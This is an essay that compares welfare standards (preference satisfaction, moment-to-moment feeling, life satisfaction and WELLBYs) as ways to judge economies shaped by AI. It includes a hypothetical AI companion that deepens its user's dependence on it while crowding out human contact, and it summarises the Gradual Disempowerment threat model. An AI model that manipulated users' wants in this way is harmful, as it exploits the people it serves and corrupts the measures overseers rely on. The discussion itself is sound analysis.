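# Non-preference welfare standards as benchmarks for AI-shaped economies

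## Why not judge an economy by whether people get what they want?

A welfare standard is a view of what makes a person's life go better. Economists rely on one whenever they call a policy, a market or a tax an improvement. They nearly always use the preference standard, which holds that people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer. Other standards use criteria such as how people feel, how they rate their lives, what they are able to do and be, or whether they have certain things that benefit anyone, wanted or not.

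Philosophers and economists disagreed about these standards long before anyone worried about AI, but AI makes the disagreement matter more in practice. AI systems that recommend, write, sell and keep people company can influence what people want, and firms can then sell it to them. In such an economy, a yearly rise in the number of satisfied preferences would be very weak evidence that anyone's life had improved.

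The preference standard became the default for good reasons, and any replacement gives up some of its advantages. People usually know more about their own lives than an official does. Their choices leave records that economists can count. An analyst who goes by preferences also never has to decide whether opera is better than football.

### Preferences, prices and the first welfare theorem

A preference ordering ranks a set of options for one person. For any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent, and the preferences never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rational choice theory uses such orderings, and it permeates modern economics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*.

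A preference ordering shows which options a person prefers, but not by how much. To measure that, economists use willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something. Someone who would pay up to $12 for a ticket but pays $8 gains $4, which economists call consumer surplus. Adding up every buyer's surplus gives a rough estimate of what a market is worth to its customers.

Adding gains across people is contentious, because the same sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists who want to avoid it can use the Pareto improvement, a change that at least one person prefers and that leaves nobody worse off by their own preferences. Most real policies make someone worse off, but a policy that meets this standard is hard to object to.

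The first welfare theorem connects this idea with markets. Suppose everything people care about has a market, no buyer or seller is large enough to move prices, everyone knows what they are buying, trades have no side effects on outsiders, and people would always like a little more of something. Then, once trading settles at prices where supply equals demand, no Pareto improvement remains, meaning nobody can move up their own ordering unless somebody else moves down theirs. The result holds even if one person owns almost everything, so it doesn't guarantee fairness. It is still the main formal reason to think competitive markets serve people well.

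The theorem takes preference orderings as fixed from the start and uses them to compare outcomes. If trading changes those orderings, "better off by their own preferences" no longer has a single meaning. Any restatement of the theorem for an economy with AI agents must account for this too.

Measuring welfare by willingness to pay can count persuasion as a gain. For example, a product costs 5 to make and sells for 5, and a buyer would pay at most 5 for it, so the purchase brings no surplus. The seller then persuades the buyer, who would now pay 20. An economist who uses this measure records a gain of 15, although the product and its price are the same as before.

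In a worse version, the seller spends 12 per buyer on persuasion and raises the price to 20. The table gives two scores for each version, one based on what the buyer wants after the persuasion and one based on what the buyer wanted before it.

| | Total gain, by the later wants | Total gain, by the earlier wants |
|---|---|---|
| Price stays at 5, persuasion is free | 15 (buyer 15, seller 0) | 0 (buyer 0, seller 0) |
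| Price rises to 20, persuasion costs 12 | 3 (buyer 0, seller 3) | −12 (buyer −15, seller 3) |

In the bottom row, the same sale is either a small gain or a sizeable loss, depending on the date at which the buyer's preferences are measured. The theorem doesn't specify which date to use. The earlier preferences aren't necessarily the right ones, since the buyer may have underrated the product until the seller told them the truth about it. The sales records would be the same whether or not that had happened.

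### Galbraith, Hayek and the origin of wants

The classic attack on fixed preferences is the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958; 1998 edition). Galbraith began from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more of a thing a person has, the less another unit adds. Applied over a lifetime, the principle implies that extra output should matter less as a country grows rich, since people buy bread before cable television. Galbraith argued that economists escaped this conclusion in two ways. They declined to compare one person's satisfactions at different dates, on the ground that the richer man "is a different man", and they treated wants as given, whose origin did not concern them.

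He thought the second habit indefensible. He imagined a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. Finding the goods that calm him is a kindness. But if the man bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirs them to greater effort, the man may wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith described two ways in which production creates wants. People passively come to want what they see their neighbours have, and producers deliberately create wants through advertising and salesmanship. He put American spending on advertising and salesmanship in 1987 at roughly 110 billion dollars. He called the combined result the dependence effect.

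Galbraith objected to defending a process by citing wants that the process itself had created. Readers often mistake this for an attack on frivolous or showy consumption, but as Econlib points out, he allowed that a society could have an admirable case for satisfying even bizarre or frivolous wants.

He cautiously concluded that nobody can assume welfare is greater at a higher level of production, because it "may be the same". He also argued, more boldly, that a demand that would not exist unless it were contrived has no urgency, so the last increment of output is worth nothing, leaving aside the effect of advertising.

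Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepted almost all of the premise. Innate wants probably extend no further than food, shelter and sex, he wrote, and people learn to want everything else by living among others who have it. But he rejected the inference that a want is worthless if its supplier created it. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written them, and schools work hard to give children a taste for poetry that they would not otherwise have. The inference would make literature and most of civilisation worthless.

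Hayek also thought that Galbraith relied on ambiguous phrases like "production creates the wants", which suggest, without quite asserting, that producers determine what people want. Hayek argued that no producer can do this, because its rivals are also trying to influence consumers, and consumers learn from other people's example, which he considered a much stronger influence than any one seller's pressure. But he conceded, importantly for this report, that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

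Hayek's literature example defeats the bold conclusion. Where a want comes from does not settle whether it is worth satisfying, and a standard that threw out every socially acquired want would leave almost nothing to satisfy. The example does not refute Galbraith's cautious conclusion that if wants grow along with output, a rise in satisfied wants is weak evidence of a rise in welfare, whatever each want is worth. It even lends him some support, because it persuades readers who already believe that novels are worth having, and that belief does not come from sales figures. Distinguishing the want for Jane Austen's novels from the wants that Galbraith's demons instil requires some idea of what is good for people beyond the fact that they want it.

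Hayek did not defend the assumption of fixed preferences either. In another essay, *The Meaning of Competition*, he described competition as "a process of the formation of opinion" and complained that theories which hold the data constant miss its significance altogether. His defence of markets rested on the empirical claim that influence over people's wants is dispersed among many sellers and neighbours, with nobody in charge.

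### Wants that shrink

The wants in Galbraith's argument are manufactured preferences, which the system that satisfies them also produces. Wants can also go wrong by shrinking to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen, who give the two main accounts of these adaptive preferences, object to different things about them.

Elster's model is the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, explains that for Elster (1983) this happens unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting the unreachable. His account concerns only how the preference forms, not whether grapes are good for foxes. The objection to such preferences, as Breakey summarises it in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, is that they are not autonomous.

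Sen worried more about the deprived. People who are hungry, ill and badly housed may report contentment because they have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies", and an economist who goes by their satisfaction will conclude that they need little. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article on young people who had rejected higher education, contrasts Elster's interest in sour grapes and rationalising after the fact with the concern that Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have about self-abnegation. Sen and Nussbaum's complaint, unlike Elster's, needs an independent idea of how well the person is doing.

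Serene Khader (2011) built that idea into her definition of an adaptive preference, which is one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for basic flourishing, and that the person would probably not have formed in better ones. She also warned that outsiders can easily see adaptation where there is none. They may mistake a real constraint for a state of mind, misread a reasonable trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar form.

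There is less evidence on how common adaptation is than the size of the philosophical literature might suggest. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which found that young people's aspirations varied with their social and economic background, and that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. But she also cites David Clark, who judged in 2009 that the available evidence gave the adaptation argument only limited support. Adaptation does occur, then, but the evidence is a poor basis for assuming it of any particular person.

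Manufactured and adaptive preferences distort the preference standard in different ways. A manufactured preference leads to new spending, which an economist counts as a gain. When a preference is adaptive, the person stops asking for what they lack, so their loss isn't counted. An AI companion could cause both distortions if it made its user want more of its company and, over the same months, less of other people's. The firm that owns it would record strong demand, while the user's loneliness would go unrecorded because the user wouldn't complain about it.

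### Why AI makes the problem harder

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because AI systems become the more competitive choice in one role after another. On this account, two things have kept these institutions roughly in line with what people want. One is deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other, which is easier to overlook, is that the institutions have needed human labour and thought to run.

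Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and that labour's share of GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. People earn money by being useful and spend it, so firms have a reason to make what people want. If AI labour replaces human labour, most money will by default no longer go to workers, and that reason will weaken. Kulveit and colleagues allow that capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people prosperous. Even so, GDP could grow quickly while a shrinking share of economic activity served human wants.

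Their second argument concerns the wants themselves. They observe that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them, and that AI systems increasingly produce culture, distribute it and talk with people about it. These systems could search for compelling content much faster than human authors and advertisers ever have, and some of what they find could be deeply harmful. In the past, cultural patterns that badly damaged the people who carried them tended to vanish along with those people, and economies that failed to meet basic needs eventually broke down. These limits don't apply to an economy that can run without healthy workers.

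These two strands bear on Hayek's reply, which depended on consumers being influenced by rival sellers and by the example of other people. An AI assistant that selects what its user sees of shops and neighbours filters both influences. Whether any system can "determine" wants in Hayek's sense is an empirical question, which *Gradual Disempowerment* does not test because it is a conceptual argument. Competition between AI companies might keep influence dispersed, much as competition between advertisers did, but an economist today would have to check for the dispersal that Hayek could treat as obvious.

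The disempowerment argument has an awkward implication too. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want, so an economy that reshaped people's wants until it could meet them cheaply would count as well aligned. They address this difficulty in a footnote, replying that one can still analyse how cultural patterns affect human welfare even if culture largely determines preferences. That seems right, but the analysis needs a welfare standard that does not reduce to satisfied preferences.

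### Parfit's three theories, and a fourth candidate

The usual classification of the alternatives comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), which sorts theories of self-interest into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires; the preference standard is the economist's version of this view. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated.

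Parfit gave probably the clearest example of a manufactured preference in the literature. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one available. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if it went unmet for an hour. The rest of your day is unchanged. If the best life is the one with the largest total of fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, the injection makes your life better, because it adds thousands of strong desires and fulfils every one. Parfit found that implausible, and few readers will disagree.

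Parfit showed that we can't solve this problem by ignoring desires that a person would rather not have. People in great pain would rather not have the desire to be out of their present state, so ignoring that desire would imply that pain is not bad for them. He favored counting only global preferences, those about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer not to become an addict, and later you would prefer to be cured, so on this view the injection makes your life worse.

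This works because the verdict is the same before and after the injection. The answer is much less clear when the change also alters the global preference. Parfit considered a mild form of the problem, in which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear* and would be glad of whichever he chose. If being glad afterwards settled the matter, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He proposed comparing how strong the preference would be under each alternative and favouring the stronger. This is sensible for choosing how to spend an evening, but when sellers can strengthen preferences at will, it favours whoever persuades hardest. Another fix would be to count only the preferences people would have if fully informed.

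Parfit left open the choice between the three kinds of theory and ended by suggesting that they might combine, so that what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love and the like while strongly wanting them. Heathwood remarks in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the ten-page appendix has taken on a life of its own. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes the appendix's three-way division as "now-standard" but argues that it is inadequate.

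Sen's capability approach, which dates from the 1980s, also matters for judging economies. It looks at what a person is able to do and be, whether or not they choose to do it. Someone who could vote, study or see friends still has those capabilities if they choose to do none of these things. Capability is therefore not strictly a theory of well-being, since a person can have a wide range of options and still choose a life that isn't good for them. Robeyns, in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, separates the general approach from more specific accounts based on it, some of which concern justice or freedom rather than well-being.

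The capability approach does not automatically avoid the problem of shaped wants either, and Robeyns gives two ways it can return. If a community decides by discussion which capabilities to count, people brought up with low expectations may leave out important ones. A person may also have a real option but turn it down because they believe it is not meant for people like them, and an observer will then take this for a free choice.

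### Four tests

Each candidate for judging an AI-shaped economy faces the same four questions.

1. Independence from AI-shaped wants: could the score go up merely because an AI system had changed what people want or expect?
2. Measurability: can anyone observe the thing itself, or a reasonable indicator of it, often enough and cheaply enough to be useful?
3. Comparability across people and time: does the same score mean the same thing for two different people, or for one person ten years apart?
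4. Respect for people's own judgement: how often would acting on the standard mean overriding what people want for their own good, which is to say paternalism?

The preference standard fails the first test, for the reasons Galbraith gave and the drug case illustrates. It does better on the second than anything else available, because markets generate prices and purchases without a survey. It is weak on the third, though measuring in money hides this. Willingness to pay rises with income, so in Galbraith's example the price of mink reflects the demand of a rich minority. Economists also refuse to compare a person's satisfactions over time, so they can say little about whether a richer decade was a better one.

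No alternative seems to beat the preference standard on the fourth test as long as people's wants are their own. Hayek ended his reply to Galbraith by objecting that the dependence effect, if economists accepted it, would serve to justify coercing people into spending their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. Every alternative standard is open to a version of that objection. But deferring to a want is less obviously respectful when a company created it last month, and the more AI systems create wants in this way, the harder it becomes for any standard to pass both the first and fourth tests.

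## Can an economy be judged by how people feel from moment to moment?

Under a standard based only on how people feel, the addict in Parfit's drug case is no better off, because the fulfilled desires bring no pleasure. A company can't raise welfare by this standard just by creating a want and then meeting it, because people have to feel better as a result. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used the word "utility" for pleasure and pain, roughly this sense, in 1789. Later economists dropped his usage, partly because they thought nobody could measure feelings, and partly because they assumed that rational people who wanted to feel good would choose accordingly.

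Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, disputed both points. They distinguished between decision utility, the value an economist infers from someone's choice, and experienced utility, which is how good or bad the option feels. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally willing to use either toaster. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utility.

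Their analysis applies only where someone has already judged, on other grounds, that feeling is a relevant criterion. They did not claim that pleasure is all that matters.

### Adding up the moments

Instant utility is how good or bad a person feels at one moment, with zero for a neutral state. If u(t) is instant utility at time t, the total utility of an episode of length T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

which is the area between the curve of a person's feelings and the zero line. On a scale from −10 to 10, counting in minutes, an hour at −8 comes to 60 × −8 = −480.

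One could combine moments in other ways, for instance by taking the average or the worst. Kahneman and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that would justify the sum. They used these four:

- Adding a stretch of neutral time leaves the total unchanged.
- Making someone feel better at any moment never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch of an episode with a better stretch improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.
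- If two episodes get the same boost in feeling for the same length of time, their ranking doesn't change.

The conditions on neutral time, better moments and better stretches imply that total utility is a sum over time, but the ratings may need rescaling before they are added. Under these conditions, a rating of −8 is worse than −4 but not necessarily twice as bad. The equal-boost condition removes the need for rescaling, so an analyst can add the raw ratings, as in the −480 calculation.

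The order of events therefore doesn't matter. A miserable morning and a pleasant afternoon add up to the same total in either order, and next year's pain counts as much as today's.

The condition about replacing stretches looks false at first, because how much someone enjoys reading in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the afternoon's ratings already include this effect, since they describe feelings rather than activities. This reply works only if each rating captures everything relevant about the moment. *Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 critique, argues that it may be hard to find episodes that meet this requirement and are also fully independent of one another.

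The sum also requires that a person use the scale the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues concede that this is unlikely when someone's experiences as a baby are compared with those as an adult. Economists who compare one decade with another have a milder version of the same problem.

### Why memory and choice go wrong

Suppose the hour at −8 continues for another 30 minutes at −4. The extra half hour lowers the total from −480 to −600. Yet people may well remember the longer episode as the better one. Kahneman and colleagues found that remembered utility, a person's later verdict on an episode, roughly follows the average of the most intense moment and the last one. That average is −8 for the short episode and −6 for the long one.

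In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 people do two cold-water trials. In the short trial, each person held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for 30 seconds more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half of them did the short trial first. When later given a choice of which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

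The participants also rated their pain continuously, from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, the rating fell by at least two points during the extra half minute, on average from 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of those 21 chose the long trial. Only five of the other eleven did. The experimenters repeated the test on 37 people who did not rate their pain during the trials, and 65 per cent chose the long trial. People picked the trial whose memory they disliked less. They hadn't forgotten the extra time, since most could say correctly how long each trial had lasted.

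Studies of colonoscopy patients in Toronto found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Patients rated their discomfort every minute, and the average of peak and end discomfort had a correlation of 0.67 with their later rating of the whole procedure. The procedure's duration varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes, but its correlation with the later rating was 0.03. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for a randomly chosen half, and those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

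The extra minute made patients worse off if welfare is the sum of how they felt at each moment, but they later judged it an improvement, and an economist who inferred welfare from their choices might well agree with them. The minute could still increase the sum if it made people more willing to return for screening, which was the reason for the trial, but the benefit would then come from later health rather than from the minute itself.

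All of these episodes were short and the people in them were passive, so Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative. People may not remember a year with an AI assistant as they remember a minute of cold water. Still, a firm that uses end-of-session ratings to improve its product has a reason to work on the last few minutes of each session.

### Collecting the feelings

The most direct instrument is experience sampling, in which an app prompts people at random times of day to record what they are doing and how they feel. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) is the largest study discussed here. It uses about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, or roughly 52 each. Participants answered "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good", typically three times a day for several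 weeks.

Experience sampling avoids most errors of memory, but *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper* (Capra and Kniesner, 2025) describes it as prohibitively expensive and burdensome for large representative samples. People rarely respond during certain activities, and random prompts seldom catch uncommon ones. Smartphones have clearly made larger samples easier to collect, but people who put up with weeks of prompts may still differ from those who won't. Killingsworth's sample also left out everyone without a job, which would be a serious gap in an economy where AI was replacing workers.

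Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues (2004), in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience*, introduced a cheaper substitute, the Day Reconstruction Method. It has three steps:

1. The respondent divides the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and notes when each began and ended.
2. For each episode they write down what they were doing, where, and with whom.
3. They rate how strongly they felt each of several emotions during it.

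The full set of forms takes 45 to 75 minutes. In a test on 909 employed women, the method produced results close to those of experience sampling. The World Database of Happiness lists the women as a purposive sample, meaning they were not chosen at random. The method still depends on memory, and Capra and Kniesner point out that people may give too much weight to the peak and the end of each episode, although dividing the day into episodes at least records how long each one lasted.

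Ratings from these diaries are hard to compare across people, since one person's 5 may be another's 3. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, try to get around this with the U-index (U for "unpleasant"), which is the share of time people spend in episodes where their strongest feeling is negative. Someone who is awake for 16 hours, and whose strongest feeling is frustration during a one-hour commute and three hours of paperwork, has a U-index of 4/16, or 25 per cent. The result doesn't depend on whether they tend to give high or low numbers, as long as they do so for every emotion alike.

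The index loses detail about how strongly people feel. An hour of agony and an hour of mild irritation add the same amount to it, and a change from contentment to delight doesn't affect it. Krueger and colleagues applied the index to a representative sample of about 4,000 Americans and used it to compare the United States with France. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to critics, they said they had not attempted a comprehensive measure of well-being.

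Governments still collect little data on how people feel from moment to moment. Since 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked people to rate how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, each from 0 to 10. The questions take seconds to answer, but each answer sums up a whole day. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics came closer to day reconstruction with a well-being module in its American Time Use Survey in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021. Respondents rated their feelings during three randomly chosen activities from their diary of the previous day. These ratings can be used to compare activities, but the module has run too irregularly to track how feelings change from year to year.

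### Does more income make people feel better?

The way researchers measure feelings can change their answer to whether economic growth keeps making people feel better. In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey and found that emotional well-being rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In Killingsworth's phone data, average feeling did not level off but kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of income.

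Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together in an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They looked separately at less happy and happier people within each income group (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). Among the least happy 15 per cent or so, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and barely changed beyond it. In the middle of the distribution they kept improving steadily, and among the happiest 30 per cent they improved faster above $100,000 than below.

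They traced the original disagreement to Gallup's yes-or-no questions about whether people had felt happy, worried and so on during much of the previous day. At high incomes people gave 89 per cent of the possible positive answers, which left little room for the score to rise. The questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. A national statistician using them could easily mistake this limit for evidence that growth had stopped helping anyone.

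Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, challenged the result using the same data. Killingsworth and colleagues had tested for a change of slope at $100,000, the earlier figure adjusted for inflation. Bennedsen instead used a standard statistical procedure to find the income at which two straight lines fitted best. That income was between $175,000 and $250,000, and above it, how people felt no longer changed with income, whether they were happy or unhappy.

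This is weaker evidence for a plateau than it sounds. Only three of the fifteen income brackets lie above $200,000, and they contain just over 9 per cent of the sample. Bennedsen also notes that the method assumes a single break, and asks for more research before anyone draws a definite conclusion.

The dispute concerns a small effect. The correlation between average feeling and log income is 0.09, and the typical person in a household on $250,000 scores about five points out of 100 higher than their counterpart on $15,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the difference between a weekday and a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. These figures compare people at different incomes, so they don't show what would happen if everybody's income rose together.

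Capra and Kniesner take the 2023 result as evidence against the diminishing value of money, and so against giving extra weight to poor people in cost-benefit analysis. That seems to read too much into the result. If each doubling of income brings the same gain, a person with an income of $200,000 needs another $200,000 to get the gain that a person with $20,000 would get from another $20,000.

### What the measure could track as paid work shrinks

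Income has so little effect on momentary feeling that rapid AI-driven growth might hardly change the score. Changes in how people spend their time could matter more. A diary survey can record how long people spend at work, caring for relatives, looking for jobs or talking to a chatbot, and how they feel during each. Statisticians can then separate changes in the time spent on an activity from changes in how people feel while doing it.

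That separation is useful because an average can hide a bad change. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people without paid work, describes the time-composition effect. Many people don't enjoy working, and losing a job gives them more time for leisure. Some research finds that employed and unemployed people feel much the same on average over a day, even though the unemployed are far less satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues expect that job losses from AI could have similar results.

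A person's average mood can stay the same while her free time gets worse. In an invented example, a woman rates how she feels at 4 out of 10 during eight hours of work and 7 during eight hours of free time, so her average is 5.5. She then loses her job and fills all sixteen hours with things she used to enjoy, but she is worried and now rates how she feels at only 5.5. Her average is unchanged, and only a survey that records feelings by activity would show that every hour of her free time has become worse.

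The evidence is mixed on whether people feel worse from moment to moment after losing a job. *Predicting Emotional Volatility Using 41,000 Participants in the United Kingdom* (2022) found that unemployed people felt worse on average than full-time workers, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimate is small and imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.015 to 0.18.

Average daily feeling can also miss the most serious harm, because a survey of how people felt yesterday reaches only those who are still alive. Chan and colleagues cite a study of Danish plant closures in which mortality among people who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the year of the loss and 11 per cent higher twenty years later. A measure of total utility over a whole life would count the years lost to early death as a loss, if those years would have been good.

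### The experience machine

Even a perfect measure of feeling might track the wrong thing. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. If feelings were all that mattered to how well a life goes, you should plug in for good. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

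Some people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may worry that the machine will break, or about the family they would leave behind, even if the story rules these worries out. They may also have a status quo bias, a tendency to favour their current situation. Nozick's readers all believe they are living in the real world, so this bias would make them refuse regardless of their views on pleasure.

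In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to say whether they would leave. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay in the simulation. When he told them nothing about their real life, or that in reality they were rich artists in Monaco, about half chose to stay.

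Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which would be better for him from then on. Opinion was close to evenly divided, whereas most people had rejected Nozick's original offer. The result is also more relevant to welfare than a poll of what people would choose for themselves, because Weijers asked what was best for the stranger.

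These experiments greatly weaken Nozick's appeal to the near-universal refusal he expected, but they don't show that feeling alone is the right standard. Many of De Brigard's students said they would leave a familiar, tolerable life for a real one they knew nothing about, which is odd if they cared only about how life feels and were biased towards keeping the life they had. An even split in a survey also can't settle what is good for people. The objection still raises serious doubt about using feeling as the only standard, but it gives no reason to ignore pain or misery when a survey finds it.

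It also exposes a problem with the fourth test, respect for people's own judgement. An official who went by total feeling alone would have to regard everyone who turned down the machine as mistaken, however carefully they had thought about it. Kahneman and colleagues did not want to support interfering with people's choices. They argued that the cold-water results undermine one common defence of leaving people alone, that people generally know what is good for them. They thought the value of freedom and the risk of officials abusing their power were sounder reasons to let people choose.

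## Can an economy be judged by how satisfied people say they are with their lives?

Surveys can ask people to judge their lives as a whole rather than report their feelings at particular moments. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about yesterday's feelings, but it also asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Each person decides what to count and how much weight to give it. Someone who would rather spend an anxious year writing a novel than a pleasant one watching television can give the anxious year the higher score, even though a total of their momentary feelings would favor the pleasant one.

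The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends almost the same question. Its latest guidelines for statisticians (OECD, 2025) make it the main measure of subjective well-being, and the one to keep if a survey has room for only one. The OECD advises interviewers to ask it near the start, and never straight after questions about health or household finances, which could influence the answer. It advises statisticians to publish the average, the spread, and the share of people who answer 4 or below. The OECD reports that close to 90 per cent of its member states collect life satisfaction data.

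A reliable question gets similar answers from the same person when nothing important has changed. The OECD includes a question in its core set only if there is strong evidence that it is reliable and valid across different groups of people. People who say they are dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and those who say they are dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. These findings concern ratings of a job or a marriage rather than a whole life, but they make it hard to dismiss such answers as noise. Predicting who will quit only requires that less satisfied people tend to give lower numbers, while assigning those numbers a monetary value requires much more.

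### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. The British government uses it in appraisal, the process of weighing a proposal's costs and benefits before spending public money. Analysts estimate a policy's effect from statistical relationships, for instance between life satisfaction and losing a job, rather than by asking people how much the policy has affected their satisfaction. They then multiply the estimated change by a standard price.

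HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) sets that price at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The government's main appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (UK government, 2026), still refers analysts to this guidance for the figure. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update the guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced no update in her reply (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

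Suppose a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points for one million people for one year. The gain is

0.1 × 1,000,000 × 1 = 100,000 WELLBYs

and at £13,000 each, these are worth £1.3 billion, or between £1.0 billion and £1.6 billion over the Treasury's range.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. The lower one starts from the Treasury's existing value of £70,158 for a quality-adjusted life year (a year in full health). People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life no better than death would rate 1. A year in full health is then worth seven points, and £70,158 ÷ 7 is about £10,000. The higher estimate relies on a study in which life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, one more point is therefore worth £30,673 ÷ 1.96, or about £15,600, which the Treasury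 rounds up to £16,000.

Both estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. A small British study found that people become indifferent between living and dying at a life satisfaction score of around 2, and using 2 instead of 1 would raise the lower estimate to about £11,700. HM Treasury warns that values derived from income are very sensitive to the estimated effect of income on satisfaction. Halving that effect would double the resulting value.

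WELLBY values can also differ from what people say they would pay. Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned research on customers whose homes had flooded. In HM Treasury's version of the calculation, the WELLBY method valued the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. Surveys that asked customers to value a lower risk of flooding gave £101,500. The gap may partly reflect the difference between living through a flood and imagining one, which is a reason to prefer the higher figure.

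### The same 0.1 with no gain

Now suppose nobody's life has changed, but one person in ten gives an answer one point higher than before, perhaps because they have picked up a more positive way of talking about themselves from an AI assistant. The average rises by 0.1, and the calculation again produces 100,000 WELLBYs and £1.3 billion.

A larger survey doesn't solve this. The ONS samples more than 300,000 adults a year. If their answers have a standard deviation of 2, the margin of error on the average is less than 0.01 points. Statisticians could be almost certain that the average answer had risen and still not know whether anyone was better off.

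HM Treasury places most confidence in randomised trials. If the whole population starts answering the life-satisfaction question differently, the change affects both groups in a trial equally and cancels out. But if the policy changes how people answer, a trial can't separate that from a real improvement. Suppose half the participants get an AI coach that urges them to be grateful for what they have. Their scores might rise because their lives have improved, or because they have learned that 8 is the normal answer. An economist comparing a whole country in two different decades has no control group, so even a population-wide change in how people answer could distort the comparison.

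Economic growth makes the possible error larger in pounds. The Treasury raises the value of a WELLBY with inflation and with real GDP per head to the power of 1.3, because an extra pound matters less to richer people. If AI doubled GDP per head, the value of a WELLBY would rise from £13,000 to about £32,000 before inflation, and the imaginary gain of £1.3 billion would become £3.2 billion.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

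The WELLBY assumes that going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. But the answers are ordinal, meaning that they rank levels of satisfaction without showing the distances between them. This matters even when comparing two averages. In the invented example below, each group has two people, and the last column shows the result if answers of 4, 6 and 9 really stand for satisfaction levels of 2, 6 and 8.

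| | Answers | Average answer | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group B | 4 and 9 | 6.5 | 5 |

Group B is ahead by its answers and behind by its satisfaction, although the rescaling keeps every level in the same order.

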